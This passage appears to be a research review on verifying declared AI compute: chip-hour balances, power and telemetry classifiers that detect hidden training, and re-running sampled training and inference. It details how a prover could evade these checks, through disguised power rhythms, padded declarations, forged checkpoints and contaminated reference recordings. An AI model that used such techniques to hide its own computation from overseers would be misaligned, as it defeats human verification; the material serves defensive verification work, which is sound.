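A simple mistake can make a job much less efficient. An Nvidia lab was training a robotics model on 256 chips when it noticed unusually low utilisation. Somebody had left a debugging option on, which made the chips wait while ordinary processors checked the chips' messages. Turning it off made the job 2.5 times as efficient. Under method A, a verifier who assumed the corrected efficiency would have found 60% of the chip-hours used before the fix unexplained.

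The right peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always uses the 16-bit peak. A verifier who used the 16-bit peak for 8-bit training would credit the prover with twice as many chip-hours as one who used the 8-bit peak. In practice, 8-bit numbers usually less than double the speed. In Nvidia's tests on a newer chip, the GB200, large multiplications ran about 1.8 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. When one large training run switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit only, its throughput hardly changed, but its MFU rose because the peak in the denominator was lower.

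Method A would therefore be enforceable only if operators declared more than a total in FLOP. The verifier would also need the model's dimensions, the number of tokens, the number formats, and which chips ran each job and for how long. Companies would want to submit these details, except perhaps the chips and hours, only through a trusted cluster.

### Method B: estimating operations from power

Method B compares operations with operations, so the verifier does not have to guess how fast the declared work should have run. It measures the chips' power draw P and multiplies it by their energy efficiency e, the number of operations they do per joule:

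$$\text{total hardware FLOP} = \int_{t_a}^{t_b} P(t)\, e(t)\, dt$$

It then allows for honest repetition in the declared work:

$$\text{hardware FLOP accounted for} = \text{declared model FLOP} \times \frac{\text{HFU}}{\text{MFU}}$$

In principle, this penalises a slow prover less, because chips that are waiting do fewer operations and usually draw less power. But the verifier has to estimate two new quantities, and neither is easy to estimate.

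Energy efficiency depends on the number format and, to a lesser extent, on the values the chip multiplies. It also depends on how much data the chip moves, how much power leaks away and how fast the clock runs. Doubling the clock speed roughly doubles the operations but more than doubles the power. Temperature also affects speed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think it would be possible to model these effects accurately for any given kind of work, but the verifier does not know for certain which kind the chips were doing.

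They describe how a prover could exploit this. Suppose one server's power record is consistent with either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another's with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover claims 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but it actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can produce the results it declared, and it has done another 100 units of each job in secret. The proposed remedy is to reject any combination of claims that uses the servers so inefficiently.

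A few ordinary meters can measure the power used by a whole data centre, but the verifier has to subtract what the cooling, networking and other processors used, which introduces error. Measuring each chip separately avoids that error, but it may mean redesigning the servers to fit thousands of sensors between the chips and their power supplies.

The HFU/MFU ratio has the same weakness as the assumed MFU in method A. Suppose the prover in the example repeated a fifth of its training operations, giving a ratio of 1.2. Its chips did 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of inference. A verifier who allowed no repetition would find 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP unexplained. If the verifier allowed a ratio of 1.2 and the prover secretly stopped repeating operations, it could use that 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for undeclared work. In either case, a 5% error in the estimated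 total would add 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of uncertainty.

Method B suits inference better, because inference programs do not normally repeat operations and Baker and colleagues treat HFU and MFU as equal. A small gap remains because chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any incomplete block with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added 2–3% on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions, and at most about 9%. A verifier who allowed a ratio of exactly 1 would have to tolerate a discrepancy at least that large.

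### Method C: matching physical signatures

In Method C, the verifier records how a chip's power draw, or the amount of data flowing in and out, changes over time. If the pattern matches what a verified job should produce, that chip-hour counts as explained. The verifier doesn't have to estimate either speed or operations. Inefficient code need not cause a false alarm, provided the verifier derives the expected pattern from the same code.

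The verifier could learn what pattern to expect by running the declared job on similar chips in a trusted cluster, but any hidden functions the manufacturer put in those chips might produce a misleading pattern. The verifier could also calculate the expected pattern from a model of the hardware.

Scher and Thiergart suggest collecting the reference pattern from the prover's own data centre. An inspector would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running a permitted job, and record the power and network activity at the same time. Afterwards, the verifier would only need the sensors, unless the readings drifted too far from the reference or the prover made major changes to its software. The inspector would have to be sure of seeing the real code, which is not easy. Scher and Thiergart are also uncertain how stable these patterns remain, although earlier experiments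 had some success identifying jobs from them.

A prover could try to imitate the expected pattern. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference by making it less efficient, and that a government could afford the extra cost of about 20%. Baker and colleagues worry that a prover could compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. The prover could then show that signature for as long as the verifier expected and use the chip-hours it saved for something else. Baker and colleagues do not know how practical this would be and recommend investigating it.

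### Sparing the honest prover

Most proposed remedies are meant to narrow the gap between what the verifier assumes and what an honest prover can achieve. The verifier can start with the MFU that other companies have reached on similar work and hardware, then refine it with a theoretical model of the cluster. Baker and colleagues include such modelling in their shortlist of open problems. They write that most of these problems had received little or no research as of early 2025, although AI companies presumably do some of the modelling privately to speed up their own work.

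The verifier could also help the prover become more efficient. In the example, raising the training MFU from 40% to 50% would close the balance and save the prover a sixth of its active chip-hours. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such help would transfer technology to a possible rival. They suggest that the prover could pay for it, and argue that the transfer would be limited because many training runs already achieve around 50% MFU. That argument is weaker for clusters like Nvidia's, which had much more room to improve.

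For method B, the agreement could forbid provers from exceeding a fixed HFU/MFU ratio. A cap of 1 would prevent them from hiding work by claiming it was repeated operations, but it would make training substantially less efficient, because programs repeat operations to run more efficiently. A higher cap would reduce efficiency less but leave more room to cheat.

Combining methods can expose tricks that would defeat one of them alone. If a prover finds a way to train at a higher MFU than method A assumes, the change may alter the power pattern expected under method C. Methods A and B are harder to combine for training. At their strictest, method A assumes the fastest possible training and method B assumes no repeated operations, but a program usually cannot train that fast without repeating operations.

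Scher and Thiergart would remove some chips from the balance. Engineers would divide them into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The external connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. If the prover in the example did its inference on such groups, the verifier would no longer need to know the inference MFU. The restrictions might prevent the chips from handling images or video, and new ways of training over slow connections could make the restrictions useless.

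Some chip-hours will probably remain unexplained. Baker and colleagues list several responses, starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control. The verifier could then test more samples from the cluster in question, or ask for more detailed answers from the trusted cluster. In an emergency, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, to deter a prover from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

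### Padded declarations

A prover can also close the balance from the other side, by declaring more work than it did. Baker and colleagues identify three ways of doing this:

- Claim to have run the same job, or nearly the same job, more often than it really did. The verifier can look for duplicates and refuse to credit work that the prover could have stored and reused.
- Submit code containing calculations that have no effect on the result, and leave them out of the real run. The verifier can search for them with a compiler or an AI model that reads code, and check whether the trained model is as good as its declared compute would suggest. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of padding to counter.
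- Declare inference whose answers a cheaper calculation can predict. The verifier can require the prover to supply the intermediate results as well, which a shortcut would not produce.

Serving a smaller model than the declared one would have a similar effect. One proposal for protecting users' privacy would let companies and people with little data vouch for their own usage without further checks, but Baker and colleagues warn that small users might not notice a somewhat smaller model. If the prover in the example answered every query with a model half the declared size, it could free about 5.6 million chip-hours.

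A prover could also exploit the labels on declared work, because the verifier assumes different efficiencies for training and inference. At the percentages in the example, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours if the prover calls it training and 9.3 million if it calls it inference. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes security devices attached to AI chips, considers a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference when the whole facility is training one model.

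It also describes a way to understate the compute behind a model. The developer does part of the work in a separate job, then uses the results in the model's training as if they were ordinary outside data. The cluster's total can still balance if the developer declares both jobs, so a rule that limits the compute used for each model needs a record of where the model's training data came from.

Honest companies can overstate their work too. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 chips whose software reported an MFU of 54%, while the chips' counters indicated about 26%. The software had counted operations as if parts of the model were wider than they were, which inflated the count about threefold. Correcting this lowered the reported MFU to 18%. If a verifier had assumed an MFU of 50%, the original count would have accounted for more chip-hours than the job used, and the corrected count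 for only 37% of them.

This kind of error is likely to recur, because the formula for counting operations has to change whenever engineers design a new kind of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only some of the weights. *CCL-Bench 1.0* counts only those active weights, but uses the total number of weights if the active number is unavailable. A verifier who did the same for a model that used a tenth of its weights at a time would overstate the work almost tenfold.

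The verifier should therefore do its own count from the declared model, data and code, which Baker and colleagues think existing methods can handle. It should also examine any job that appears to have run faster than the assumed MFU allows, because the excess from an overstated job could hide a shortfall elsewhere. A correct count establishes how much computing a declared job would require, and re-running samples of the job can test whether the prover actually did it.

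### Simulations and other non-AI work

AI chips can also run weather models, physics simulations and searches for new drugs, and the balance has to include those hours. Efficiency figures for AI work are of little use for these workloads. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the matrix units in each section of an H100 can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle with 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose units can do only 256 with 32-bit numbers. A simulation that used only the general-purpose units would reach about 6 or 7% of the usual peak even if it ran perfectly. A verifier who assumed it ran at 50% of that peak would leave more than 85% of its chip-hours unexplained.

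Giving each kind of simulation its own expected efficiency solves that problem but makes simulation an attractive false declaration, since a prover could account for many chip-hours with relatively few operations. Five million chip-hours declared as simulation but used for training at 40% MFU would yield 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Some non-AI work is easy to confirm. Cryptocurrency mining produces answers that are very hard to find but take almost no time to check, so the verifier can estimate the work done from the answers. For a physics simulation, the operator can save its state at regular intervals and the verifier can re-run a few randomly chosen stretches. If the job tests many possible drugs, the verifier can repeat the test for a random sample of them.

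In other cases, the verifier might recognise non-AI work from its code, the way it moves data or the design of the cluster. Operators could show inspectors any work that is not secret. Some claims may also be implausible in themselves. For example, Baker and colleagues say that a major AI company reporting a billion dollars' worth of weather simulations would deserve suspicion.

The operator can avoid the problem by moving such work to ordinary processors or to chips built for that task. It could also do the work with a neural network and declare it as AI. Either change could be expensive for a laboratory that has already written its simulations for AI chips.

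## Detecting hidden training from power measurements

A balance of chip-hours can show how much computing a cluster did, but the verifier also needs to know what kind of work it did. Training and inference draw power in different patterns, so the verifier might be able to tell them apart with a meter, without access to the prover's code. Baker and colleagues could only propose this in 2025, as part of method C. In 2026 researchers tested the idea on real chips and in simulations, including cases where the operator disguised the work.

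### From cooperative users to disguised jobs

Workload classification means sorting computing jobs by type. Researchers record measurements from jobs whose type they already know, then use them to train a program, called a classifier, to recognise new ones. Early classifiers worked on clusters whose users had no reason to disguise their jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a set of records from a university cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They relied on power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were. According to the same paper, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against users who disguised their jobs. Nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power measurements either.

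*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested a classifier on runs that included disguised training. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. The readings, taken once a second, covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training runs, and 421 of those were disguised. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

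Rahman and Tajdari also acted as both evader and detector for five rounds, inventing new disguises and then retraining the classifier. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one disguise out of the classifier's training data and measured how often it was detected. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier in detail, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to 43–87%. For disguises that spread training over several chips, detection was at least 99.6%.

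The classifier also labelled about 3% of recordings without training as training. If that rate held in a cluster of 100,000 chips doing only inference, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. A verifier would have to ignore isolated flags and look for large groups of chips flagged together.

A more basic problem is that software under the prover's control collects the readings, so the prover could invent them or replay a recording of a permitted job. A better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three safeguards: a protected way to read the counters, a digital signature that shows the readings are new and come from the monitored chip, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. They accept that software alone cannot provide these safeguards.

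This matters less when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer does not control the machine that reports the figures. Chip telemetry is therefore more useful for domestic rules enforced by cloud companies than for a treaty where the cloud company's own government might cheat.

### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid relying on self-reported figures by attaching its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They took about ten million readings a second and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been fitted to.

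The clearest sign of training was the weight update, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip mostly waits for its memory during this step, so the current briefly becomes quieter.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. As in the telemetry study, they fitted the classifier to three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the brief quiet period raised this to at least 98%. They designed that rule with the hardest disguise in mind, though, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the rule would detect a new disguise. In the four models for which they report slowdowns, the disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

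A fast probe may reveal more than the verifier needs to know, since other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A prover could ask for a slower probe, and the detector would still work, because its accuracy fell by only two percentage points at about 38,000 readings a second. That result does not show whether the slower readings would still expose the model's design.

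Access is the larger obstacle, because inspectors would have to fit and guard a probe on every chip they wanted to monitor, or on a sample that the prover could not predict.

### The rhythm of a large training run

A meter on the cable that supplies a whole building would be much easier to install and protect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigated whether such a meter could detect a large training run hidden in a facility that had declared only inference.

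Large training runs usually synchronise thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results before any can start the next iteration. The chips draw about 30% less power while communicating than while calculating. Because they switch between the two together, the power use of the whole building rises and falls roughly once a second. Inference servers add and remove requests at every step, so their power use also fluctuates but should not follow a regular cycle.

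The rhythm of a training run drifts, because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency therefore loses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a tracker of a kind that other scientists developed for sonar and for gravitational-wave searches. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

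$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

N is the number of frames and k<sub>j</sub> is the frequency the path passes through in frame j. L<sub>j</sub> is the natural logarithm of the strength at that frequency divided by the median strength in the frame. A frequency 2.7 times as strong as the median therefore adds one point, and because the penalty λ is 1, moving to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point. A path that follows a real rhythm gains points in almost every frame and loses few by moving. A path through random fluctuations either moves often or passes through weak frequencies. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

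Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute records without the hidden run would exceed it. The hidden run made up 90% of the simulated AI load. A few small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background both with and without it. The tracker detected every hidden run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. The best fixed-frequency test's detection rate fell from 98% with a steady rhythm to 23% with moderate drift.

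A simple meter is enough, but an agreement would need to specify how it takes readings. It must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With each reading averaged over a full second, it fell to 32%, because the averaging smoothed out a rhythm that repeats about once a second. The minimum of two readings a second assumes the meter has no anti-alias filter, which would remove fast fluctuations before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

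A false-alarm rate of 1% every five minutes would give a facility with no hidden training about three false alarms a day. To monitor longer periods, Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores from successive five-minute records into one running test, designed to raise a false alarm in at most 0.1% of cases. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run.

### What disguising the rhythm costs

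Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. At 43 settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute records. Two of the other three lowered detection to 76% and 88%, but made training take 159% and 375% longer.

The last setting lowered detection to 45% without slowing the chips, and a related disguise lowered it to 27%. Both made training less effective, so the operator needed more computing to produce an equally good model. The table shows their results over a simulated day, with 200 runs for each.

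| | More expensive disguise | Cheaper disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute records detected | 45% | 27% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute for the same result | 267% | 93% |

The disguise with the lower overhead was also harder to detect, so a strategic prover would choose it. When Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings to suit that disguise, its overhead fell to 81%. Longer monitoring would not necessarily catch the remaining 13% of runs. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the same test would not have flagged them no matter how long it ran.

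The prover also has to hide the extra compute from the balance. At 93% extra, a secret run that would normally need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the prover would have to conceal almost twice as many chip-hours. This makes the two methods together harder to defeat than either one alone.

These figures come from training a model with 30 million weights on one Nvidia A100. The example model in the discussion of chip-hours had 500 billion weights, about 17,000 times as many, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the figures would be similar at that scale. They also measured how much four of the disguises slowed the work on the A100.

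The power readings are all simulated. For training, Kimpson and colleagues adapted an existing model whose parameters come from published measurements of chips and data centres. Its creators reported that its output resembled public power records, but they could not check it against detailed facility data, which companies keep private. The simulation of inference is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and have not compared it with measurements. The detection threshold depends on this simulation. If inference in real data centres has a steadier rhythm than the simulation assumes, the same threshold will raise more false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them will miss more training.

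One recommendation is to set the threshold for detecting training from power records of the actual facility, taken when it is known that no training is running. A verifier would need to confirm by some other means that no training was running at those times before it could use the meter to detect training.

Energy storage could also flatten the rhythm of training before it reaches the meter. A data centre might install storage simply because grid operators dislike large loads that swing every second. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, because it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the server racks, inspectors would again need access close to the chips.

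### Comparing a chip with its declared work

All these methods rely on known signs of training, which disguises can weaken. Scher and Thiergart's version of method C instead flags anything that departs from recordings of the declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with a current probe on one H200 and found no earlier experiment of this kind that used sensors outside the chip.

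He recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second, using a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating answers and idling. He split the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of the current's pattern, such as how its fluctuations were spread across frequencies.

The verifier's set of approved recordings, called the reference, has two parts. Kimpson used the first part to fit an isolation forest, a program that repeatedly splits the data at random, for instance by whether a feature is above a certain value, and counts how many splits it takes to separate a window from all the others. An unusual window needs few splits and gets a high score.

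The second part sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson scored a separate set of recordings of declared work and chose the value that 95% of them stayed below:

$$\tau = Q_{0.95}\{s(x) : x \text{ is a window of declared work in the second part}\}$$

Here s(x) is the score of window x and Q<sub>0.95</sub> is the 95th percentile, which was 0.629. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger it.

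Kimpson ran the monitor on recordings from a separate day, in which one chip alternated between declared inference and 188 episodes of hidden training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson counted all 188 as detected, including 47 that began while an alarm was already active. The rest triggered new alarms, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle for all but half an hour of it. At the same rate, probes on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The half hour of inference produced no alarms, but it was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour for each chip.

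The margin was also thin, with declared work scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored about the same, so an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

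A classifier fitted to examples of training from the same chip also detected all 188 episodes. Two classifiers that Kimpson fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings did less well on his own recordings. The one fitted to disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. His equipment differed from theirs, which may explain some of these errors, but inspectors' equipment would also differ between sites.

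### What the first declaration has to include

The reference comes from the prover's own chips running work the prover has chosen, so the check depends on the prover's first declaration being complete and honest. Kimpson repeated the test with parts of the reference missing.

| Work in the first part (fits the score) | Work in the second part (sets the threshold) | Hidden training | Declared work |
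|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers, reading prompts, idle | Writing answers, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Writing answers | Writing answers | 164 of 188 episodes began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Writing answers | Writing answers, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second case, the inspectors recorded too little, and the monitor flagged idle chips as violations. This makes the monitor useless, but the failure is easy to notice. In the third case, idle time was missing from the first part but present in the second, so it scored as highly unusual. This raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then stopped raising alarms, even for the reading of prompts, which was missing from both parts and should have been flagged.

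Training that takes place while inspectors are recording does the same damage. If it gets into the first part, the program learns to treat training as normal, and if it gets into the second, it raises the threshold. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor miss a hidden run completely, while raising no alarms on declared work.

Inspectors can test a monitor that has raised no alarms by running a job they know to be training. The monitor in the third case flagged only 0.17% of training windows, compared with 100% for a working monitor, so a single test would have revealed the fault. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test job therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would.

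These results suggest that an agreement should require the prover to declare every kind of work its chips do, including idle periods, and require inspectors to include all of them in both parts of the reference. Inspectors would also need to record on several days. In a small test, Kimpson found that references from a single day flagged 29% of answer writing from other days, compared with 11% from the same run. Before introducing a new kind of work, the prover would have to give notice and let inspectors record it.

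Maintaining the reference could become a heavy burden for a company that serves many models and often changes its software. Kimpson tested three kinds of work with one small model and did not examine how the reference would grow for such a company. A longer list of permitted patterns might also make it easier for hidden training to resemble one of them.

The hardest requirement is knowing that no training took place during the reference recording. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may compare each weapon with a template but must first establish that the template is a real warhead. A current probe cannot establish that the reference is free of training, because inspectors need the reference to interpret the probe's readings. They would need other evidence of what the chips were running, for example from supervised access to the code or from re-running a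 sample of the work. Data from network taps might provide a separate check.

### Where training and inference overlap

A verifier could also mistake other repetitive work for training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of work that repeated regularly without training a model, including inference requests arriving at fixed intervals and a non-AI program with a similar cycle. Three classifiers each labelled at least 97% of these records as training. Honest operators may well do such work. Running a large batch of test questions through a model repeats the same steps, and servers that only read prompts can behave similarly under constant load. The facility would need to declare these jobs in advance or be able to explain them after an alarm.

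Asynchronous training lacks the expected rhythm because groups of chips do not wait for each other at every iteration. The same three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of simulated asynchronous runs. The 100% result came from a test in which the meter recorded a single job without any background work. Kimpson and colleagues designed their tracker for synchronous runs and exclude asynchronous ones from their main claims.

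When the rules permit some training, a verifier also needs to know which job is running and whether it exceeds the permitted size. A rhythm in the power measurements shows only that the job resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues say total energy use would help, but that it gives only a weak bound on the amount of computing when the operator is trying to deceive the verifier.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference within one project. A language model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take most of the computing. None of the four studies from 2026 reports a test of such a run. The closest evidence comes from Kimpson's experiment, in which one chip switched between inference and short episodes of training. The experiment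 suggests that a probe could detect the weight adjustments on a chip that did both.

A company can also use one group of chips to generate the answers and another to adjust the weights. The first group is doing real inference, and its power use may be the same as that of chips serving customers. A probe on the second group might reveal the training but would miss most of the compute behind it. An agreement that limits training compute would therefore have to state whether answers generated for training count towards the limit, and require provers to declare which inference jobs produced them.

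## Re-running samples of declared work

To check that a chip did the job the prover declared, the verifier can repeat part of the job and compare the results, which researchers call re-execution. Power readings can suggest what kind of work the chip did, but they cannot show that it was the declared job. Re-execution is the main proposal for the accuracy check, and the balance of chip-hours also depends on that check.

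Repeating all the declared work would take a second fleet of chips as large as the first, so the verifier repeats a random sample in a trusted cluster, where the prover's weights, code and data stay secret. In principle, the verifier could replace the repetition with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Such proofs are currently far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check language models' answers, cites a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

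### Repeating a stretch of training

Training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through the run. With two neighbouring checkpoints, the code, and the data that came between them, anyone can start from the first checkpoint and see whether training leads to the second. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as proof-of-learning, a way for a developer to show that it had done the computing behind a model. For an international agreement, the check could have four steps:

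1. Before training, the prover commits to its code, its data, the order of the data and the starting weights by handing over their hashes.
2. During training, it hands over the hash of each checkpoint as soon as it saves one.
3. Later, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. The prover loads the files into the trusted cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The trusted cluster trains from the first checkpoint of each pair and compares the result with the second.

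The two results will rarely match to the last digit, so the verifier has to allow some distance ε between the declared checkpoint W and the repeated one Ŵ:

$$\lVert \hat{W}_{i+1} - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance ε must be large enough for honest runs to pass but small enough for forged ones to fail. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, so a workable value may exist.

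The prover in the chip-hour example trained a model with 500 billion weights in 55.6 million chip-hours. If it saved 1,000 checkpoints, each segment between them took about 55,600 chip-hours, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 56 hours to repeat one. If the prover had falsified a tenth of the segments, checking 22 at random would expose it 90% of the time but occupy the trusted cluster for 51 days. With 10,000 checkpoints, 22 checks would take five days, but the prover would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

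### Forged training records

Re-running a segment of training shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, who wanted to prove which data went into a model, also required that nobody who skipped the training be able to produce a record that passes this check. Re-execution alone cannot establish this, so the verifier needs additional tests for particular kinds of forgery.

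A prover could join segments from two different runs. Every segment would be genuine except the one that contains the join. In a run with 1,000 segments, 22 random checks would include that segment only 2.2% of the time. The remedy is to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the size of the weight changes.

A more sophisticated prover could choose the starting weights, the data or the data order so that training ends at weights the prover already has. Making the starting weights and data order verifiably random defeats any forgery that needs a carefully arranged sequence. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint performs unusually well on the data just before it, as models normally do on recent training data. According to Baker and colleagues, the 2023 experiments supported these defences, but such experiments have been limited.

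The declared code may itself be the trick. A prover could submit a "training" program that copies finished weights out of the data file, and the trusted cluster would reproduce the result perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only code with the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of training:

$$g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1,\dots,g_i)$$

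Here X<sub>i</sub> is a batch of data, f is the model, and L measures how wrong its output is. The gradient g<sub>i</sub> shows how to change the weights to reduce that error, and u is the rule for applying it. The verifier can calculate the gradient with its own program and require u to be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters. A prover would then have to hide any trick inside f or L, so the verifier can concentrate its search there.

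Small omissions are harder to find. If a prover trained on forbidden data in five of the 1,000 segments and left that training out of the record, 22 checks would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those segments. Reinforcement learning is also hard to check because the model generates its training data during the run, so nobody can shuffle it in advance. The verifier would have to examine how the program generates the data instead. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all these defences are heuristic, so a new kind of forgery might pass.

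The scheme is also somewhat circular. The accuracy check relies on compute accounting to limit the spare compute available for forgery, but compute accounting relies on the accuracy check, so an error in either weakens the other.

### Why identical jobs give different results

An honest prover may be unable to reproduce its own results exactly. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

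A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. It affects how the software splits up the arithmetic, as do the chip and software version. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in the batch can also affect which weights process a token.

Most rounding differences don't change the output, but sometimes two tokens are almost equally likely and rounding determines which one the model picks. The answers then diverge, because each token depends on the ones before it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of the same input, even though it always took the most likely token.

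Programs normally choose tokens partly at random, using numbers calculated from a starting value called the seed. Reusing the seed gives the same numbers but does not affect rounding. An operator can control variation in rounding by keeping the batches identical or by using deterministic kernels, which are low-level programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size. He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that such kernels produce identical results if the model, software and device stay the same. The verifier then only has to check whether two outputs are equal. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exactly repeatable inference and think fairly simple methods can remove all of them.

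### Checking answers with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed their main method, Token-DiFR, for operators who have not removed these differences. At each position, a language model gives every possible token i a score ℓ<sub>i</sub>. The program adds random noise g<sub>i</sub>, which it calculates from the seed and multiplies by a setting called temperature, T. It then picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can calculate the same noise and measure how far the prover's token t* fell short of the winner:

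$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

δ is zero if the verifier would have chosen the same token. Rounding differences can produce a small δ, but a large one must have another cause. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

The verifier feeds the prover's finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. This is typically three to five times as fast as regenerating the answer token by token, and it prevents one early mismatch from disrupting the rest of the comparison.

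Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and roughly a million output tokens for each configuration. The honest runs used two types of chip and several ways of dividing the work between chips. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its scores measure how well the method separated honest runs from altered ones while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

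| Change from the declared set-up | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
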